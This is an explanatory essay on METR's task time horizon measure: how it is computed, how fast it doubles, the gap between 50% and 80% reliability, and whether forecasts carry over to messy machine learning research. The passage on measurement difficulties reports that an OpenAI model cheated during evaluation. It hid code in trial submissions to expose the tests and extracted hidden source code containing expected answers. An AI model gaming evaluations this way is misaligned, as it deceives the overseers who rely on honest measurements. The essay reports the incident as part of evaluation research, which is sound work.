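# Does the growth in AI agents' task horizons extend to messy machine learning research?

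## What a task time horizon measures and how it is used to predict research ability

A task time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has found that the horizon of the best available agent doubles every few months.

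The task horizon of the best AI models grew from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. A simple way to estimate when agents could do a month of machine learning research, the work of finding better ways to build and train AI models, is to count how many more times the horizon must double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) took a month to be 167 working hours and extrapolated its trend to reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Horizons have since grown faster than that trend. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes about two more doublings, so at the latest measured rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a month-long horizon in the summer of 2027.

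But the month in that calculation is a month of the kind of work METR measures, which is mostly software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In research, by contrast, goals are often unclear, feedback is sparse, and researchers spend much of their time recovering from errors. Whether the 2027 date is relevant to research depends on what a horizon measures.

### How METR measures a horizon

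METR gives people and agents the same tasks, each with written instructions, a place to submit an answer and a scoring program. The tasks are self-contained, so nobody needs to know a company's history or code to attempt them.

METR then pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of these timed attempts, known as baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (an average taken on the logarithms, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt). This excludes failed attempts, and on the longer tasks of the original study only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on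 the forum LessWrong, and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. Where nobody produced a usable time, METR uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR now runs each agent six times per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. When a program scores a task on a scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research engineering tasks, for instance, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check runs that look like cheating and rescore them if necessary.

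The last step turns the passes and fails into one number. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. Task length is measured in human time and plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from ten to twenty. Two fitted numbers describe the curve. One is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the other is how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve crosses 50% at 4 hours and 50 minutes.

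METR estimates the trend by plotting the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, note in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The curve-fitting that estimates each horizon therefore does not create the exponential growth.

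METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by how long they take a person, because agents often seem to fail at stringing many actions together more than at any single step. A task that takes a person longer should therefore be harder for an agent too. This held up well on the original tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounted for 83 percent of the variation in average success rates.

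A task's measured length depends on how well the person being timed knows the project. METR times people who are new to each task, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a task that METR measures as a month long would take one to four days for someone who already knows the project, as researchers at an AI company do.

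### The task suites

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and take between one minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems, and are all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 to place models from before 2023 on the same scale. Each of these is a single step from a software developer's day and takes between one and 30 seconds.

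One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a program to convert data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by writing code for graphics chips while keeping all the tool's features. The seven RE-Bench tasks, which make up four percent of the suite, are the closest to machine learning research. Each gives the agent a score to improve, which a researcher with a half-formed idea does not have.

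In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or an agent could game the scoring. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and estimated the rest.

The next revision came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's results on a new set of tasks. The set includes tasks far longer than any in the original suite and more open-ended ones, some of which test judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates,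 according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Measured times are expensive to collect because timing one person on a month-long task costs a month's pay, and half of the people timed may fail. As the tasks have approached the lengths that matter for research, METR has therefore had to rely more on estimates.

### Doubling times and the current frontier

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Using the enlarged task suite of January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days). Faisal cites a November 2026 figure of about 3.6 months from a report by the news site The Information.

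Growth in task horizons has probably sped up, but the reported doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months are not directly comparable. In January 2026, the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, compared with 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 on the new task suite. The old suite gave 165 days for models since 2023, so about half of the drop from 196 to 131 came from looking at a more recent period and the other half from changing the tasks. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR also reported a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 alone, which is faster than the 3.6 months reported in November.

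The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own METR suite. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would make growth look faster than it was. The result within METR's suite is much steadier. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation in several ways, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent.

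Any one agent's horizon is far less certain than the trend. If the tasks in the suite are easy for their length, all the agents' horizons come out too high together, but this does not change the slope, so Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single point. By 2026, horizons had also become harder to measure because the suite was running out of tasks that agents could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66, but Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

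Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) started to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon is much shorter if such runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and neither choice gives a clean measure of what the agent could have done honestly.

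The new task suite of November 2026 was meant to raise the limit on the horizons that could be measured. On it, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours, so the result is near the top of that range. ErnestScribbler calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as one person typically differs from another. For a 40-hour week, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours.

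| Agent | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
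| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – | Faisal |

### Two common misreadings

A task horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work on its own for a week, although people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR thinks of a long task as something more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix turns up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't give an agent a long horizon. METR explains that this is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the problems up.

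An agent can also be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. At the horizon itself it fails half the time, and its success rate rises only gradually as tasks get shorter. The failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour job may therefore be one that GPT-5 will never manage, however often it tries, and the horizon doesn't show which jobs those are. The horizon also covers only the kind of work in the suite, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

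### From the trend to research work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated only to software tasks, and only on the condition that their results generalise to real-world work. Extending the forecast to a month of machine learning research takes a longer argument. Roughly, it claims that the horizon on METR's tasks will reach a month on schedule, and that research is harder for agents than those tasks by a fixed factor. A fixed factor would add only a fixed number of doublings, so agents would do a month of research some fixed time after they do a month of METR's tasks. The argument rests on five premises.

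1. The horizon on the suite grows steadily. This is the best supported of the five. The growth has lasted since 2019, through three versions of the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise a good deal else in METR's method, do not dispute it. The weak spot is the rate. Depending on the starting year and the tasks, METR's own figures run from three months to seven, and a past trend does not guarantee the next doubling.

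2. Human time measures difficulty for agents, at long lengths too. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for agents and compared this with how long it took people. Overall the two rise together, but between 2 and 30 minutes the line is nearly flat, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for agents than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The best agents crossed that flat stretch after GPT-4, and some of the growth since 2023 may have come cheap. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line. For tasks of a week or a month nobody can be so sure, because the human times there are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler raises a further worry, which only METR has the data to check: if stronger people took on the harder tasks, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be off.

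3. Messy work lowers the horizon by a factor that does not grow. Agents do worse on messier tasks, which METR identifies with a list of 16 features, such as whether the task is novel or its setting keeps changing. If messiness cuts every agent's horizon to a tenth, say, the trend for messy work runs parallel to METR's and arrives later. If the cut gets deeper as agents improve, the two lines drift apart and the delay has no fixed length. Kwa and colleagues saw similar trends on the messier and the cleaner half of their tasks, which favours the premise, but even the messier half came with automatic scoring.

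4. The reliability at which METR quotes horizons is enough for research, or the gap to what is needed stays constant. An even chance of success may do for an experiment that is cheap to repeat and whose failure is obvious. It will not do for a long project in which each step builds on the one before and a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. In the original study the horizons at 80 percent were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50 percent and doubled at nearly the same pace. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure 95 percent with any confidence.

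5. Research can be divided into tasks of the kind measured. Much of it can: somebody has to write the training code, run the experiments and fix what breaks, and a program can check most of that. Choosing a research direction is another matter, because success there is hard to define and slow to show. It is also where the usual training method for agents, reinforcement learning, is hard to apply, since it works best when a computer can check the answer. Someone has to do the dividing, too, and then decide whether the pieces add up to a result. If people keep that part of the job, agents can take over a large share of the hours in a research project without being able to carry out the project.

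## Extrapolating the trend: a lower starting point versus slower growth

If agents have a shorter horizon on messy work but it grows at the same rate as on other tasks, a forecast is delayed by a fixed amount, usually a year or two. If the horizon also grows more slowly, the delay is greater for forecasts about longer tasks.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose an agent's horizon is H today and doubles every D months. After t months it is H × 2^(t/D), so it reaches a target length T after D × log2(T/H) months. Now suppose messy work divides the horizon by a constant k. The wait becomes D × log2(kT/H) months, which is log2(k) doubling times longer. This delay is the same for a week-long task as for a year-long one.

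| Factor by which messy work cuts the horizon (k) | Doublings lost | Delay at one doubling every 7 months | Delay at one doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 29 months | 15 months |
| 33 | 5.0 | 35 months | 18 months |

The factors 5 and 18 come from a comparison in which outside contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the people who maintained METR's code. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, got the factor 33 by comparing OpenAI's figures for its own internal work with the horizon that benchmark scores would predict, both at 80 percent success. At the latest growth rate, even a factor of 33 delays agents by only a year and a half. If their horizon on METR's tasks reaches a month in the summer of 2027, a horizon 18 times shorter on messy work would reach a month in the autumn of 2028.

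Now suppose that the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on messy work every 7. In two years the clean horizon grows about a hundredfold and the messy one about elevenfold, so the ratio between them grows about ninefold. An eighteenfold penalty today would become 170-fold. Agents would reach a month of messy work in the summer of 2030, three years after they reach a month of clean work. They would reach a year of messy work four years after a year of clean work. Each doubling of task length adds 3.4 months to the delay, which is the difference between the two doubling times.

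Kwa and colleagues use OpenAI's o1 as an example. It had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month. If its true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, each of the eight doublings would take an extra 0.6 years, making the forecast date 4.8 years later.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the target partly because new hires take about that long to become useful to a company. An agent with a month-long horizon might pick up a project's context the way an employee does, which would remove some of the contractors' disadvantage. Their central estimate for reaching that target was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide, although the paper gives the end of the interval as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the median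 estimate was 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on only seven frontier models. The 80 percent interval accounts for noise in the tasks, the runs and the human times, but not for future changes in the trend or the difference between test tasks and real work, which they considered the source of most of their uncertainty.

### Growth in other domains

The broadest comparison of growth rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people and calculated time horizons from public scores. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own suite, so the horizons are rough.

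METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain where it could measure a horizon, but the horizons themselves differed widely. They were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, competition maths and programming, and doubled every two to six months. When agents had to operate websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. A fiftyfold gap would produce about that lag, since it equals 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. A narrow weakness can cause such a gap. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures its designers examined.

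Among METR's domains, Tesla's self-driving software is the exception, having improved more slowly than the others, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, making up a tenfold lower starting point would take five and a half years, compared with one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Self-driving is also the only one of these domains with data from real use instead of a benchmark. It shows that exponential growth in one domain does not guarantee equally fast growth in another, but one product measured by a different method is not enough to conclude that AI generally improves more slowly on real work.

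The agreement among the other domains is weaker evidence than it looks. A critic of the METR chart, writing on the news site Transformer, objected that the other benchmarks share the chart's flaws: many of the times given for humans to complete the tasks are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. METR agrees with much of this. It expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It also suspects people tend to build benchmarks in domains where AI is about to improve. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

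WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 machine learning problems on unusual data, is closer to research than most of the benchmarks METR compared. In one problem, the agent must train a model to recognise a shape, such as a star or a pentagon, among scattered points. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, reports a doubling time of 4.8 months (95 percent interval 3.8 to 5.8). Horizons grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the same model.

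Nobody had timed people on the WeirdML problems, so the creator asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the creator's own guesses for three of the problems were 3 to 8 times lower than the models'. Adjusting all the human times to match those guesses cut the horizons by about the same factor, but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. The 38-hour figure is therefore close to guesswork, although the growth rate hardly depends on the time estimates. A program still scores every answer, so WeirdML can't show how fast agents improve at research that has no such score.

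### From human time to difficulty

WeirdML also gives a reason to doubt that human time measures difficulty for agents. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon when it needed a high score than when a low score was enough. If human time fully captured difficulty, the two horizons would be the same. WeirdML's creator suggests that a person could take as long on a problem that needs a brilliant insight and little code as on one that needs a lot of routine code and no insight, but an agent would have a huge advantage on the routine one. Errors in the estimated human times may explain some of the effect. If the effect is real, and research needs more insight than METR's tasks do, agents will do worse at research than the time it takes people suggests.

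On METR's own suite, Nguyen and Fithian tested the relation directly, using results from 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α is the agent's ability. β is the slope parameter, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log2(t) with f(log2(t)), a curve that is the same for every agent and can bend to fit the data. They then repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task groups and predicted the results on them. The curve scored better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

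Because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the correction matters most for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and it moved some of their estimates outside METR's 95 percent intervals. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability α itself, rescaled to fit the same chart, the trend was almost identical to the one METR published. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growth in ability even where the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

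A forecast about month-long tasks depends on those hours being right. The tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond that. If it flattens between a week and a month, agents will cross that range quickly, as they did the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If it steepens, the horizon will grow slowly even if ability rises as fast as before. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

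Cotra offers a reason to expect flattening. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project can usually be split into parts, and a year-long one nearly always can. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide the work, and the team might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. It would probably work less well for research than for ordinary software, because the next step in research often depends on the last experiment's result.

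### How much the data can settle

Few tasks in the suite are long enough to test any of this. In March, Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so almost all the evidence that could distinguish it from a stronger agent came from about 15 tasks, many with estimated lengths. When METR (2026) added long tasks in January, the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon, but it was still 2.3 times the estimate.

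As agents approach the limit of the suite, horizon estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. A 20 percent cut equals only about a month of growth. But because the correction was larger for recent models, it also lowered the estimated growth rate, and that effect increases the further the trend is extrapolated.

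ErnestScribbler's robustness check suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on forecasts. Including uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around horizons by only 14 percent. Even the error that shifts every horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast by only about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, which would add less than a month to the time it takes horizons to grow from a 40-hour week to a month. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people took the harder tasks, but that bias would mean METR has underestimated growth.

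None of these checks can show that past growth will continue. METR finds that an exponential trend fits models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-shaped trend because it sees no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to the data from the enlarged suite. All four fit about equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

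### Cotra's forecast for 2026

When Cotra made a forecast on January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up.

Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. By February, apparently half the doublings that Cotra had expected for the year had already happened. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon on software tasks like those in METR's suite would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure a horizon that long.

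In November, METR measured a horizon of one working week. That is 1.7 times Cotra's January median and less than half her March guess, although the March guess concerned METR's older kind of task. The January forecast started from a reasonable level but underestimated growth. The horizon grew about eightfold in roughly a year, or three doublings, while the long-run trend implied slightly fewer than two. The March guess relied partly on a single new model whose estimated horizon had a very wide interval, and partly on agents having built a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra noted that those projects came with unusually precise specifications.

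### Reasons growth could speed up or slow down

Kwa and colleagues expected the growth rate to change for three main reasons. Training models to act as agents and using AI to help with AI research could speed it up. Limits on computing power could slow it down, though better algorithms could partly offset this.

AI companies have trained agents mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Some of the resulting gain may be a one-time boost. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, argues that growth will slow once that share becomes sizable, because reinforcement learning can then expand only about as fast as the total supply of computing power.

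The boost has come without any very large jumps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by then, and some people had expected eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was about 50 percent faster than before, which fits a gradual gain from reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the doubling times alone how much of that gain will last.

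AI help with research could have a more lasting effect, because better models would help build still better ones. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

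If the acceleration compounds, AI agents will reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks before the summer of 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation on that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI is closer to automating its own research than expected, but is less sure that the process will be self-reinforcing. More capable models do more research work, but that work also requires experiments, which need computing power. A doubling of progress without a serious shortage rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but one could still appear later, when AI does much more of the work and the supply of chips has not kept up.

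How the gap between clean and messy work changes also depends on what caused the acceleration. More reinforcement learning could shorten the doubling time on METR's automatically scored tasks while leaving the doubling time on messy research almost unchanged. Faster AI research could shorten both, if companies use it to learn how to train models on work that is hard to score. Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that the gap has been widening, which would mean that task horizons are growing more slowly on messy work.

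## The gap between 50 and 80 percent reliability

People who hand over a research project usually want better odds than the 50% chance of success that defines the 50% horizon, and horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives reliability as one reason people still do many tasks that take much less than an hour.

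Raising the required reliability from 50 to 80 percent shortens the horizon about fivefold. If that factor stays constant, agents should reach a given horizon at 80 percent reliability 2.3 doublings after they reach it at 50 percent, or about eight months later at the latest growth rate. The delay could be longer if the factor is growing, as it appears to be in some of METR's recent results.

### One curve for every success rate

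METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is its slope parameter. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h / t)^β. If β is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds. If β is smaller, the odds improve more slowly as tasks get shorter, so the agent is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

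Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, β is log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86. (This β goes with natural logarithms. Written with log2, as in Nguyen and Fithian's version of the formula, the same curve has a β of about 0.60.)

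In November 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. With a β of 0.86, an agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 8 hours, a 95% horizon of 1.3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The last two figures are implied by the curve, and METR has not measured them.

If agents reach a month-long horizon at 50 percent reliability in the summer of 2027 and β stays at 0.86, they would reach the same horizon at 80 percent reliability in the spring of 2028 and at 99 percent in late 2029.

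### Is the gap growing?

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. This ratio held steady over time, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference within the margin of error.

The ratios for newer models vary more. These are METR's figures on the task suite of January 2026:

| Agent | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
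|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes | 8 |
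| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon doubled from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6. People discussing the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons used to grow together but had begun to diverge. The models released after Opus 4.6 don't continue the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro has half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon, so which model is ahead depends on the success rate used to compare them.

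Across the whole table, the best 80% horizon grew from 10 minutes to just over 3 hours in 14 months. It doubled 4.2 times, while the 50% horizon doubled at least 4 times. Comparing only two endpoints is crude, but it gives no sign that the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

The ratio for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. If the model's 50% horizon were at the lower end of the interval Cotra reported, the ratio would fall from ten to less than five.

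### Why the 80% horizon is fragile

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, calculated as a robustness check. METR fits an agent's results on tasks of every length with a curve that has only two parameters, h and β, so it can't estimate the 80% horizon separately from the rest of the curve.

This can give a new model a shorter 80 percent horizon than earlier models even if it is no worse at anything. Suppose the new model improves only on very long tasks, which earlier models solved a fifth of the time. The curve has to rise at the long end, and it can do so by flattening, which makes it fall to 80 percent at a shorter task length.

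Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a failure where the curve gave a 99.9 percent chance of success counts ten times as much as one where it gave 50 percent. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve would predict one failure in about 290 runs on such a task. With the β that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6, about 0.59, it predicts one in 50. A few of these failures can therefore shift the fit from the steeper curve towards the flatter one. The suite also has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

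In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how much this matters by taking the results for Opus 4.6 and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon therefore fell from ten to less than five, although the results on tasks of 15 minutes or more were unchanged.

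The modelling mistake that METR corrected that month had a similar effect. The fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve somewhat too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. For earlier models, the correction changed the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

One way to keep failures on easy tasks from distorting the fit is to add a reliability ceiling, a success rate that an agent does not exceed however short the task is. METR tried a ceiling of 99.5% by multiplying the whole curve by 0.995. It based the figure loosely on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. A ceiling hardly affects the 50% horizon directly, but it greatly shortens horizons at high success rates. In the 40-hour example, with h and β unchanged, it cuts the 99% horizon from 12 minutes to 5, and there is no longer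 a 99.9% horizon because that rate is above the ceiling.

METR also tried curves that approach 100 percent more slowly, and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives narrowed the gap by lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raising the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent.

The original curve, with a single slope β shared by all agents, best predicted tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than information. With one β, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is the same for every agent, and METR's results for Opus 4.6 put it at about 5.2. The shared slope's better predictions are a good reason to doubt that the high ratios of early 2026 reflect a real change. They do not prove that the ratio is constant, because the shared-slope model assumes it is.

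Errors in the human times widen the gap further. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a task listed at one hour really takes four, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a one-hour task, which lowers the 80 percent horizon. Among the longest tasks, those with overestimated lengths tend to raise the 50 percent horizon of the strongest agents.

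METR tried to remove this noise by adding more of it, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to none. The method is very uncertain, but it made the different curves agree much better for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 6.0 |
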